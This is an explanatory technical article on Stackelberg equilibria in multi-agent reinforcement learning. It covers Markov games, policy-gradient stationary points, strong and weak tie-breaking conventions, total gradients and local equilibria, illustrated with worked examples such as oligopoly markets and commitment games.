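# Stackelberg equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning: stationary points, gradient domination and what they guarantee

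## What are Markov games, policy gradients and stationary points?

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other players, the followers, see it before choosing their own. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents learn from rewards to act in a shared environment. Stackelberg games arise there when one learner must commit to a choice and the others then adapt to it. Examples in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) include a teacher that picks tasks for a learning student, and the designer of a reward model on which a language model then trains.

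Such a leader often learns by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing its policy slightly in the direction that raises its value fastest until no small change helps. The policy where it stops may not be a good one, and stating this precisely requires some terminology.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single agent acting over time. It consists of

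- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s,a) for each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution ρ over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

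A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Its value is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect when it follows the policy from state s,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. If no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here. The agent maximises the average of V(s) over the starting distribution, which is a single number for the whole policy. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

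Garrido-Merchán's running example is a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the agent stays in the right-hand cell once it gets there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy always steps right. Its expected discounted return is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one.

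How often a policy visits each state turns out to matter as much as what it earns there. The discounted state visitation distribution records this:

d(s) = (1−γ) · [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …].

Early visits weigh more than late ones, and the factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to one. An agent that starts in the left cell of the corridor and always steps right spends 12% of its discounted time there, 11% in the middle cell and 77% in the right one. If it always steps left, it spends 100% of its discounted time in the left cell.

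### Several agents: the Markov game

A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, keeps the states, discount and starting distribution of a Markov decision process, but gives each agent its own actions and reward function. All agents see the state and act at the same time, and the rewards and next state depend on all their actions. Each agent has its own policy, but its value depends on every agent's policy.

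When the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with rewards and transitions averaged over the other agents' actions. A policy that is optimal in this process is a best reply to the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

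A two-state game from Garrido-Merchán shows how much these notions can differ. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and play alternates between the states whatever the players do. In state 0, the row player wins 1 if both players pick the same action and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1, the row player's first action earns 0 if the column player picks its first action and 3 if it picks its second. The row player's second action earns 2 and −1 in those same cases. The discount factor is again 0.9. Suppose that in both states the row player picks its first action 80% of the time and the column player picks its first action 25% of the time. Starting from state 0, the row player's value is 6.71.

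That number describes the pair of policies and is a poor measure of the row player's policy alone. If the column player switches to its best reply (its second action in state 0, its first in state 1), the same row policy is worth −1.26. At the Nash equilibrium, the row player randomises evenly in both states. The column player randomises evenly in state 0 and plays its first action twice as often as its second in state 1. The row player's value is then 4.74.

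Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Their proofs do not provide a way for learning agents to find one.

### Policy gradients

With finitely many states and actions, a policy is a finite list of numbers, so its value is an ordinary function of those numbers and one can climb it. Policy gradient ascent computes the gradient, takes a step along it and repeats. If θ stands for the numbers that describe the policy, the gradient is

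∇V = 1/(1−γ) · E[∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)],

where the average runs over states drawn from the visitation distribution d and actions drawn from the policy. These are states and actions that the agent meets anyway, which is why it can estimate the gradient from its own experience without knowing the transition rule.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study two ways of choosing the numbers that can both represent every policy or come arbitrarily close to it. The direct parameterisation uses the action probabilities themselves. The derivative is then very simple:

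∂V/∂π(a|s) = d(s) · Q(s,a) / (1−γ).

Raising the probability of an action increases the agent's expected reward in proportion to how good the action is and how often the agent reaches a state where it can take it. A gradient step can make probabilities negative or stop them adding up to one, so projected gradient ascent moves to the nearest valid policy after each step.

The softmax parameterisation gives each state–action pair an unrestricted score θ(s,a) and sets

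π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ exp θ(s,a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in state s. Every list of scores is a valid policy, so the projection disappears, and practitioners mostly prefer this form. It has a price. Some optimal policy is always deterministic, and softmax scores only approach a deterministic policy as they run off to infinity. The derivative for an action also picks up a factor π(a|s), becoming d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1−γ). An excellent action that the current policy takes one time in a thousand therefore contributes only a thousandth of its advantage to the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty, a log barrier, that keeps the policy away from such near-deterministic corners.

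The value is not a concave function of the policy under either parameterisation, as Agarwal and colleagues show with a small example, so concavity cannot guarantee that a stationary point is a global maximum. A corridor without slipping, where the agent gets only two moves, shows why concavity fails. Let p be the probability of stepping right in the left cell and q the probability of doing so in the middle cell. The agent needs both steps, so the value is 0.9pq. Along the line p = q this is 0.9p², which curves upwards. Distant rewards generally take several good choices in a row, and the probabilities of those choices multiply.

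Without concavity, policy gradient methods are still guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, given enough smoothness and accurate or unbiased gradients. Agarwal and colleagues call this weaker result the folklore guarantee.

### Stationary points

A point x* in a set X is a stationary point of a function f, for an agent that maximises f, if

(x − x*) · ∇f(x*) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

The left-hand side is the first-order gain from moving towards x, so the condition holds when no feasible direction has a positive first-order gain. In the interior of X, the gradient must then be zero. On the boundary, it may be large, provided that it points out of the set. The boundary case matters because every deterministic policy is at a corner of the set of policies. When people speak loosely of a vanished gradient under the direct parameterisation, they should mean this constrained condition. Equivalently,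 a projected gradient step of any size leaves the point unchanged.

The condition is local and doesn't establish how good the point is. For example, the function f(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ on the interval from −1 to 2 has slope 12x²(x − 1), and four points satisfy the condition.

| x | Slope | f(x) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −24 | 7 | a local maximum, at the edge |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | a flat shelf, the one-variable counterpart of a saddle |
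| 1 | 0 | −1 | the global minimum |
| 2 | 48 | 16 | the global maximum, at the edge |

Gradient ascent with small steps ends at −1 from any start below 0. From a start between 0 and 1, it moves slowly left and stalls at the shelf. Only starts above 1 lead to the best point, so a random start in the interval reaches it one time in three.

A policy can also be stationary without being optimal. For example, the agent that starts in the left cell of the slippery corridor and always steps left has a value of 0, the worst possible, yet every component of its direct policy gradient is zero. In the left cell, both actions have a Q of 0, because an agent that did reach the middle cell would turn back without collecting anything. In the middle cell, a step right would be worth 0.8, but the policy never goes there, so d is 0. If the agent instead starts in each of the three cells a third of the time,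 the middle cell gets some weight, the derivative for stepping right becomes positive, and the policy is no longer stationary. This works quite generally for a single learner, because when the starting distribution covers the states, an inequality called gradient domination ensures that every stationary point is globally optimal.

With several agents, one applies the test to each agent separately, holding the others' policies fixed. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) defines a stationary joint policy this way. Every Nash equilibrium is stationary, since an agent that cannot gain at all cannot gain to first order. Showing that a stationary joint policy is a Nash equilibrium requires a separate argument. The same paper notes that most analyses of multi-agent policy gradients had proved convergence to a stationary point but left open how good that point was.

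*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses the projected-step test to give a new proof that Nash equilibria exist. The projected gradient step is a continuous map from the set of joint policies to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some joint policy unchanged. Where the converse holds, that policy is a Nash equilibrium. Fink's proof used Kakutani's theorem, a more general result for maps that send each point to a set.

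### Moving first

The idea of giving one agent the first move, rather than treating all agents alike, comes from economics. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg published a book on competition between firms, which appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In the simplest version of his model, two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as total output rises. The leader sets its quantity first. The follower sees that quantity and chooses the output that maximizes its own profit. The leader can predict the follower's response to every quantity it might choose, so it picks the quantity that earns it the most given that response. In the textbook case, the leader produces more than it would if both firms chose at once, the follower produces less, and the leader's profit rises.

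The leader's advantage here comes from commitment. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the leader must be unable to back out, and the follower must see the commitment before moving. An announcement alone is not enough, because once the follower has settled on its smaller output, the leader would like to reduce its own, and a follower who expected that would not have cut back. A leader may also commit to a random mixture of actions. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in a finite two-player game the leader then does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves.

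In a Markov game, the leader commits to a policy and the followers learn their replies to it. A lone follower faces an ordinary Markov decision process as long as the leader's policy stays fixed. When the leader changes its policy, its own value changes both directly and through the followers' replies, as in the earlier example where the row player's value went from 6.71 to −1.26. The leader therefore has to maximize a function that gives its value with those replies included, and the results so far for single learners don't guarantee that this function has only good stationary points.

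When does a zero gradient mean that the leader has found the best possible commitment? This question still arises in current work. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) runs a projected gradient method for the leader from several random starting points, and its guarantee explicitly assumes that at least one run reaches a global maximiser. A proof that every stationary point is a global maximiser would make both the assumption and the restarts unnecessary.

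## What is a Stackelberg equilibrium with one leader and several followers?

With one follower, the leader has to predict the solution of a single Markov decision process. Several followers also affect one another, so once the leader's policy is fixed, they face a Markov game among themselves. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, give the example of a government that sets a tax rate for a group of companies. Each company tries to maximize its revenue at that rate, but its revenue also depends on the other companies. The government, which may care about social welfare instead, has to anticipate the outcome of their competition when it chooses the rate.

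### The definition

Write π for the leader's policy and ν = (ν₁, …, ν_N) for the policies of the N followers. V_L(π, ν) is the leader's value and Vᵢ(π, ν) is follower i's value, both averaged over the starting distribution ρ. The followers are at a Nash equilibrium of their game if

Vᵢ(π, ν) ≥ Vᵢ(π, νᵢ′, ν₋ᵢ) for every follower i and every policy νᵢ′,

where ν₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other followers. BR(π) is the set of joint policies ν that pass this test. With a single follower, it is the set of best replies to π.

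Suppose for now that BR(π) contains exactly one joint policy, ν*(π), for every leader policy. Substituting it into the leader's value gives the reduced objective,

Φ(π) = V_L(π, ν*(π)),

which depends on the leader's policy alone. A Stackelberg–Nash equilibrium is a pair (π*, ν*(π*)) in which π* maximises Φ. Zhong and colleagues also write the leader's task as a bilevel problem: maximise V_L(π, ν) subject to ν ∈ BR(π).

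In a Stackelberg equilibrium, each follower's policy is a best reply to everyone else's, but the leader's policy usually isn't a best reply to the followers' policies. The leader chooses between π and π′ by comparing Φ(π) with Φ(π′), and the followers behave differently under π than under π′.

### What commitment is worth

Garrido-Merchán works through a game with one follower and no states. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

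| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Up, because Up gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to Up is Left. So (Up, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader a payoff of 2.

Now let the leader commit to playing Up with probability p. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it plays Right when p is below one half and Left when p is above it. The leader's reduced objective is therefore

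Φ(p) = 3 + p for p < ½, and Φ(p) = 1 + p for p > ½.

At p = ½ the follower is indifferent. If it breaks the tie towards Right, the leader earns 3.5, the most it can get from any commitment and 1.5 more than in the Nash equilibrium. If it breaks the tie towards Left, the leader earns 1.5. (Φ also has a local maximum at p = 1, worth only 2.)

A leader who commits to Down induces Right and earns 3, which contradicts Garrido-Merchán's claim that a leader who can't randomise captures none of this gain. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) uses the same game with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs, and correctly reports that the leader earns 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to Down and 2.5 by mixing evenly. Two thirds of the gain therefore comes from commitment alone and the rest from randomising.

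As with von Stackelberg's two firms, the leader's commitment must be binding, because once the follower plays Right, the leader would rather play Up all the time and earn 4.

### Strong and weak equilibria

When BR(π) has several members, Φ(π) has no value until someone says which member the followers choose. Game theorists use two conventions:

- strong (or optimistic): Φ(π) is the maximum of V_L(π, ν) over ν in BR(π);
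- weak (or pessimistic): Φ(π) is the minimum of V_L(π, ν) over ν in BR(π).

Under the weak convention, the commitment game has no equilibrium. Committing to p = 0.49 earns the leader 3.49, and p = 0.499 earns it 3.499, but at p = ½ the follower switches to Left and the leader's payoff drops to 1.5. The leader can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but cannot reach it, so no commitment is best.

A strong equilibrium always exists if the states and actions are finite and the players use stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. The set of pairs (π, ν) with ν ∈ BR(π) is bounded. It is also closed, because weak inequalities between continuous functions define it, and nonempty by Fink's theorem. Since V_L is continuous, it has a maximum on this set.

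The best commitment in the example falls exactly on a tie for a general reason. In a one-shot game with one follower, the leader's payoff is linear over any range of mixtures that draw the same reply, so it is highest at a corner of that range. Each corner is either a pure action or a mixture that leaves the follower indifferent between replies. A leader that has to randomise to do its best will therefore typically need the follower to break a tie in the leader's favour.

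With one follower, the choice of tie-breaking convention usually matters little. The leader can change its strategy slightly so that the reply it wants becomes strictly best, and lose almost nothing. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in finite two-player games the strong and weak conventions give the leader the same value for almost all payoffs. The slight change fails only if the desired reply is never strictly best, for instance because another action always earns the follower the same payoff.

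How far short the leader should stop depends on how exactly the follower optimises. Suppose that the follower is only sure to come within ε of its best payoff. For p below ½, it can then play Left with probability ε/(1 − 2p), and each time it does so the leader loses 2. The leader can count on

3 + p − 2ε/(1 − 2p),

which is largest at p = ½ − √ε, where it equals 3.5 − 2√ε. With ε = 0.01, the cautious leader plays Up only 40% of the time and can count on 3.3. An error of a hundredth in the follower's learning costs the leader a fifth of a point.

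Some formulations adopt one of the conventions implicitly. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a leader that makes side payments to followers, each of whom solves a separate Markov decision process with the payments added to its rewards. Such a process often has more than one optimal policy, so ties are common. Wei and colleagues choose the payments and the followers' policies together to maximise the leader's objective, subject to each follower's policy being optimal. As they point out, this yields a strong equilibrium, because the optimisation selects the optimal policies that best suit the leader.

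### When the followers have several equilibria

Φ can also be ambiguous when followers play against one another, even if none of them is indifferent. Suppose a leader enters a market with probability q, and two followers simultaneously choose between standards A and B. Each follower earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The leader earns 1 if it stays out. If it enters, it earns 3 when both followers choose A and 0 otherwise. The followers' game has three equilibria, whatever the leader does.

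| Followers' equilibrium | Φ(q) | Best q | Leader's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 + 2q | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose B | 1 − q | 0 | 1 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1 − q/4 | 0 | 1 |

The slope of Φ is 2, −1 or −¼ depending on which equilibrium the followers play, so the leader can't tell which direction to move until it knows the equilibrium. *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* extends the strong and weak conventions to this case. Under the strong convention, the followers play the equilibrium that is best for the leader, and under the weak convention, they play the one that is worst. The strong leader enters and expects 3, while the weak leader stays out and gets 1.

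The nudge that worked for a single follower does not work here, because when both followers choose B, each strictly prefers B whatever the leader commits to.

Settling on the leader's favourite equilibrium may also be against the followers' interests. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which the leader loses the total that its two followers gain. The followers earn nothing unless they pick the same action. If the leader plays its first action, they earn 2 each by coordinating on their first action and 3 each by coordinating on their second. If the leader plays its second action, they earn 1 each and 100 each, respectively. An optimistic leader plays its second action, hoping that the followers will coordinate on their first and it will lose only 2. But the followers do better by coordinating on their second, and then the leader loses 200.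 If it had played its first action, it would have lost at most 6.

Li and colleagues therefore study a robust leader, which maximises its value against the worst equilibrium the followers might play. The set of exact equilibria can change abruptly when the leader's policy changes slightly, and it can be empty in games with infinitely many actions. So Li and colleagues let the followers play any ε-equilibrium, in which no follower can gain more than ε by switching, and take the limit of the leader's guaranteed value as ε shrinks to zero.

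This limit can be much lower than the value against exact equilibria. In another of their examples, two followers choose efforts a₁ and a₂ of any size from 0 upwards, and both earn

x = a₁a₂ / ((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)).

The leader chooses a number a₀ ≥ 0 and earns 4a₀ − a₀² − 2a₀x. In the only exact equilibrium neither follower makes any effort, because if one did, the other could always gain by trying harder. Then x = 0, so the leader chooses a₀ = 2 and earns 4. But if both followers make an enormous effort, x is close to 1 and neither can gain more than ε by changing its effort. A leader that allows for this can guarantee no more than 1 as ε goes to zero. The gap between 4 and 1 arises because the followers' efforts have no upper bound. With finitely many states and actions, the followers' ε-equilibria under a fixed leader policy approach exact equilibria as ε shrinks, and the limit agrees with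 the weak convention. At any given ε a shortfall remains, as in the commitment game, and followers that learn by gradient steps always stop at some ε above zero.

A leader that knows something about how its followers learn needn't assume they will reach the best or the worst equilibrium for it. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) defines the leader's problem using an oracle, a rule that assigns to each leader policy an equilibrium of the followers' game or a probability distribution over equilibria. The leader maximises its expected value under that rule. In practice the oracle is whatever algorithm trains the followers. Specifying an oracle makes Φ a function again, though Φ can still jump where the oracle switches from one equilibrium to another.

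### Followers that look ahead

The equilibrium of a Markov game depends on how far ahead the followers look. Zhong and colleagues assume myopic followers, which maximise only their immediate reward in each state. Their example is firms entering a market that aren't sure the dominant firm will still be there later. A far-sighted follower maximises its whole discounted return, as the definition above requires. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) models a boat that patrols harbour targets against an attacker who sees where the boat is. A patient attacker waits until the boat has committed to one of the two most valuable targets, then strikes when it is safe.

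Myopic followers make the leader's problem much easier, because their reply in a state depends only on what the leader does in that state. The leader can work backwards, solving a one-shot commitment game in each state with its future value added to its payoffs. Algorithms for myopic followers exploit this. When followers are far-sighted, the leader's plan for one state affects their behavior in others.

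A small example shows the difference. In the first state, a follower can stop, which ends the game with a reward of 0 for everyone, or continue to the second state. There the leader can keep, which gives the leader 3 and the follower −1, or share, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. The game then ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

If play starts in the second state, the leader should always keep. But if it starts in the first state and the leader always keeps, a far-sighted follower stops at once and the leader gets nothing. The leader does better by keeping with probability ½. The follower then expects 0 whether it stops or continues, so under the strong convention it continues, which gives the leader 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. For a myopic follower, both actions in the first state give an immediate reward of 0, so under the same convention it continues whatever the leader plans, and the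 leader can always keep from either starting state.

No stationary commitment is optimal from both states when the follower looks ahead. If the starting distribution puts weight w on the second state, keeping with probability ½ is best until w reaches 9/11, or about 82%, and always keeping is best beyond that. In the single-agent case, by contrast, one policy is optimal from every state. A designer can therefore spread a single learner's starting distribution over more states, as in the corridor, without changing which policy is best from each, but doing the same for a leader may change its best commitment.

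Bucarey Lopez, Ordóñez and colleagues (2019) prove by counterexample that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in stationary policies need not exist in a discounted Markov game. This result is compatible with the existence argument above, which fixes the starting distribution and considers only stationary policies. A later version, *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, shows that such equilibria exist in several classes of games, including those with myopic followers.

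Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* that working backwards fails with far-sighted followers, even if the leader knows their long-run values exactly. Their example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. A leader who reasons backwards takes the larger share at once, which gives the leader 1 and the follower 0, although another outcome would give them 2 and 4 respectively. The researchers consider the myopic assumption an even less reliable shortcut, because it ignores the follower's future.

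### Commitments with memory

Vorobeychik and Singh originally published a theorem that every discounted game of this kind has a strong equilibrium in stationary policies. In their corrected version, they mark the theorem as false and give a counterexample from Vincent Conitzer. Play moves through three states in a fixed order and stays in the third. In the first state, only the follower's action matters. Left gives the follower a tiny positive payoff and the leader −M, where M is large, while Right gives both 0. In the second state, only the leader's action matters. Up gives the follower −M, Down gives it 0, and the leader gets 0 either way.

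A stationary leader can't make its action in the second state depend on what the follower did in the first. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader loses M. A leader with memory can commit to Up after Left and Down after Right. If the discount factor is close to 1, the follower then plays Right and the leader loses nothing. Since M has no upper limit, the best stationary commitment can be arbitrarily worse than the best commitment overall.

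The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a more familiar case. Gerstgrasser and Parkes note that a leader can get the follower to cooperate by committing to tit-for-tat, which copies the follower's last move. Without memory, the leader could commit only to a fixed probability of cooperating, and the follower would defect in every round.

In both games, a memoryless policy would be enough if the state recorded the follower's last action. The modeller's choice of what to include in the state therefore determines which threats and promises the leader can make. A general history-dependent policy may have no finite description, which is why Vorobeychik and Singh compute only stationary commitments. They also find that stationary policies suffice in zero-sum games and in team games where the leader and follower share the same rewards and discount factor.

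*Stackelberg stopping games* (2025), which studies games where players choose when to stop, suggests that the leader needs memory to keep track of the value it has promised the follower. The paper defines v(x, w) as the most the leader can expect in state x if the follower's value from then on must be exactly w. The leader's value satisfies a recursive equation when w is fixed in this way, but not otherwise. In Conitzer's example, the state is the same after Left and after Right, but the leader has promised the follower −M in one case and 0 in the other, so a stationary policy cannot keep both promises.

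A stationary commitment lacks signals as well as memory. Letchford and colleagues show that a leader can gain from sending signals, though never in a one-shot game with two players. In their example, the follower can end the game at once and collect 1, leaving the leader with 0, or continue to a second state. There, the leader earns 2 and the follower a small ε if they play Up and Left. If they play Down and Right, the leader earns 0 and the follower 2. Any other combination gives both players 0, and there is no discounting.

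If the leader plays Up often enough to make Left the best reply, the follower expects at most ε from continuing, so it ends the game. If the leader plays Up less often, the follower plays Right if it continues. The leader gets 0 in both cases. Suppose instead that the leader draws Up slightly less than half the time, say 40%, and, when the game reaches the second state, tells the follower which action it drew. With ε = 0.1, the follower expects 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.24 from continuing, which is more than the 1 it gets from ending the game, and the leader expects 0.8.

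Letchford and colleagues also prove that finding the best stationary commitment is NP-hard for any positive discount factor. They encode a logic problem in a game where chance picks one of several clauses and play may then pass to a state for one of the variables in it. The leader's action in that state represents the variable's truth value. Because a stationary leader must act the same way there whichever clause came before, it can earn the maximum only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. The problem stays NP-hard if the leader can remember a fixed number of steps, and even with unlimited memory if the leader can't send signals. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method, including gradient ascent, finds the best stationary commitment in every Markov game.

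## What is a stationary point of the leader's problem?

Because gradient ascent may miss the best stationary commitment, proofs about gradient methods for leaders have a more modest target, a stationary point of the reduced objective Φ. (The word has two meanings here. A stationary commitment depends only on the current state, while a stationary point satisfies a condition on the gradient.) A leader policy π* is a stationary point of Φ if

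(π − π*) · ∇Φ(π*) ≤ 0 for every leader policy π.

This is the single-agent condition with Φ in place of the value. The gradient is the new difficulty, because Φ depends on the leader's policy both directly and through the followers' replies.

### The total gradient

Write x for the numbers that describe the leader's policy and y for those that describe the followers' policies. Each follower i controls its own part yᵢ and climbs its own value Vᵢ. Collect the followers' gradients in one list,

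F(x, y) = (∇_{y₁}V₁, …, ∇_{y_N}V_N).

If the followers' reply y*(x) lies in the interior of their policy sets, no follower can gain to first order, so F(x, y*(x)) = 0. This remains true as x changes, so the derivative of the left-hand side is also zero:

F_x + F_y · Dy*(x) = 0.

F_x and F_y are the matrices of derivatives of F. Dy*(x) is the followers' sensitivity, which records how far each number in the reply moves when a number in x changes. Solving for it gives

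Dy*(x) = −F_y⁻¹ F_x,

and the chain rule then gives the total gradient,

∇Φ(x) = ∇_x V_L + Dy*(x)ᵀ ∇_y V_L.

The first term is the partial gradient, the only part an ordinary policy gradient learner computes. The second is the sensitivity of the followers' policies to the leader's policy, multiplied by the gradient of the leader's objective with respect to the followers' policies.

The implicit function theorem justifies these steps near a given point if F is continuously differentiable and its Jacobian F_y is invertible. Exactly one smooth solution y*(x) of F = 0 then passes through that point. Other equilibria may exist further away, so the followers must also have a unique reply, or at least stay on the same branch of replies. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) derives the formula for one follower, where F_y is the Hessian (the matrix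 of second derivatives) of the follower's value. The paper extends the formula to several followers by assuming that, for each x, the followers' gradient ascent always leads to the same Nash equilibrium.

Finite games often violate these conditions. A follower's best reply is usually deterministic, so it lies at a corner of the policy set, where the follower's gradient need not be zero. Small changes in the leader's policy don't change this reply until the follower becomes indifferent between actions, at which point the reply jumps. In the earlier commitment game, where the leader plays Up with probability p, Φ has slope 1 on both sides of its jump at p = ½. A leader that starts at p = 0.4 and follows this slope reaches ½, loses 2 points when the follower switches to Left, and continues to p = 1. It ends with 2, although stopping just below ½ would have given it almost 3.5.

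Softmax scores create another problem because adding the same constant to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. F_y can therefore be invertible only if a convention, such as fixing one score per state, removes this freedom. In *Learning in Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, Das, Nortmann and colleagues assume such a convention. They also give the follower a bonus for acting randomly, which makes its best reply unique, but they still have to assume that the Hessian is invertible.

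In a zero-sum game with one follower, the leader's value is minus the follower's, so its gradient in y is zero wherever the follower's is. When the follower plays its exact reply, the second term of the total gradient therefore vanishes, and the partial and total gradients agree. In other games they usually differ, however well the followers have learned.

### Three firms in one market

Suppose a leading firm produces x and two followers produce y₁ and y₂. Production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus total output. Follower 1 earns y₁(1 − x − y₁ − y₂), which is flat in y₁ when 1 − x − 2y₁ − y₂ = 0, and follower 2's condition is the mirror image. Together they imply that each follower produces (1 − x)/3. The price is then also (1 − x)/3, so

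Φ(x) = x(1 − x)/3.

The leader does best at x = ½, where it earns 1/12. If all three firms chose at the same time, each would produce ¼ and earn 1/16.

| | Simultaneous equilibrium | Stackelberg equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each follower's output | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Price | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Leader's profit | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| Partial gradient | 0 | −1/3 |
| Total gradient | 1/6 | 0 |

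The partial gradient is 1 − 2x − y₁ − y₂, which is zero at the simultaneous equilibrium. If the followers' output were fixed, the revenue from a little more output would cancel the loss from the lower price. But each follower cuts its output by a third of whatever the leader adds, which raises the leader's profit and contributes x/3 to the total gradient. At x = ¼, the two followers' contributions add up to 1/6.

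A leader that follows its partial gradient can therefore converge to a different solution, even if it starts at the best commitment. When the followers reply perfectly at every step, the partial gradient is (1 − 4x)/3, so a leader that starts at ½ moves down to ¼ and loses a quarter of its profit. Faster followers can't prevent this, because the leader's updates go in the wrong direction.

The leader also has to invert the whole Jacobian, including the terms that link the followers to each other. If follower 2's output were fixed, follower 1 would cut its own output by half of any increase in the leader's. A leader that used this one-half response for both followers would expect total output, and hence the price, to stay the same however much it produced. It would expand until x = 1, where the price and the leader's profit are zero.

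Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a well-known method, accounts for a single learning step by the opponent. Fiez and colleagues explain that this amounts to replacing −F_y⁻¹ with the opponent's learning rate. LOLA can stop at points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria. In the three-firm market, a leader that assumed a learning rate of 0.1 for both followers would stop at about x = 0.29. It would reach ½ only if the assumed rate were 1/3, which matches the followers' true sensitivity.

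Fiez and colleagues simulated a market with one follower, in which the price was 100 minus total output and the unit costs were 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. They added noise to every gradient. When each firm followed its partial gradient, the outputs converged to the Nash equilibrium, 30.67 for the leader and 33.67 for the follower. When the leader followed the total gradient with more quickly shrinking steps than the follower's, they converged to the Stackelberg equilibrium, 46 and 26. The leader's exact profits at these two points are 940.4 and 1,058, a gain of one eighth. (The paper gives slightly different figures, 944.4 and 1,048.2.)

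### Local equilibria

The total gradient is also zero at minima and saddles of Φ, so a definition of a local equilibrium needs second derivatives. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, call a pair (x*, y*) a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if

- the leader's total gradient and the follower's own gradient are both zero;
- the Hessian of Φ and the Hessian of the follower's value in y are both negative definite, so each function curves strictly downwards in every direction.

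The leader is then at a strict local maximum of Φ, and the follower is at a strict local maximum of its own value, though neither maximum has to be global.

To check the leader's curvature without solving for the reply, let g(x, y) be the total-gradient formula evaluated at any pair of policies. The Hessian of Φ at a stationary point is

g_x − g_y F_y⁻¹ F_x.

Fiez and colleagues recognise this as a Schur complement, the matrix left after eliminating the follower's variables from the full system of derivatives. In the three-firm market it equals −4/3 + 2/3 = −2/3, which matches the second derivative of x(1 − x)/3. In a zero-sum game where the leader's value is V, it reduces to V_xx − V_xy V_yy⁻¹ V_yx.

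A point can pass this test but fail the test for a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the leader maximises V = x² + 4xy + 2y² and the follower minimises it. The follower's reply is y = −x, so Φ(x) = −x² and the leader's best choice is 0. But if the follower's choice were fixed at 0, the leader would earn x² and could do better by moving away from 0. The point (0, 0) is therefore a differential Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Ordinary gradient play, in which both players follow their partial gradients at the same speed, still spirals into it.

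Fiez and colleagues found such points when training generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce data that a discriminator cannot tell from real data. On a small two-dimensional dataset, training ended at points that passed the Stackelberg test but failed the Nash test for the generator. They also prove that, in zero-sum games, every stable differential Nash equilibrium is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

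A local equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee about the leader's payoff than a global one. When the follower's best replies are unique, every Nash equilibrium has the form (x, y*(x)), so a leader at the global maximum of Φ earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium. At a local maximum of Φ, the leader can earn less than in some Nash equilibrium.

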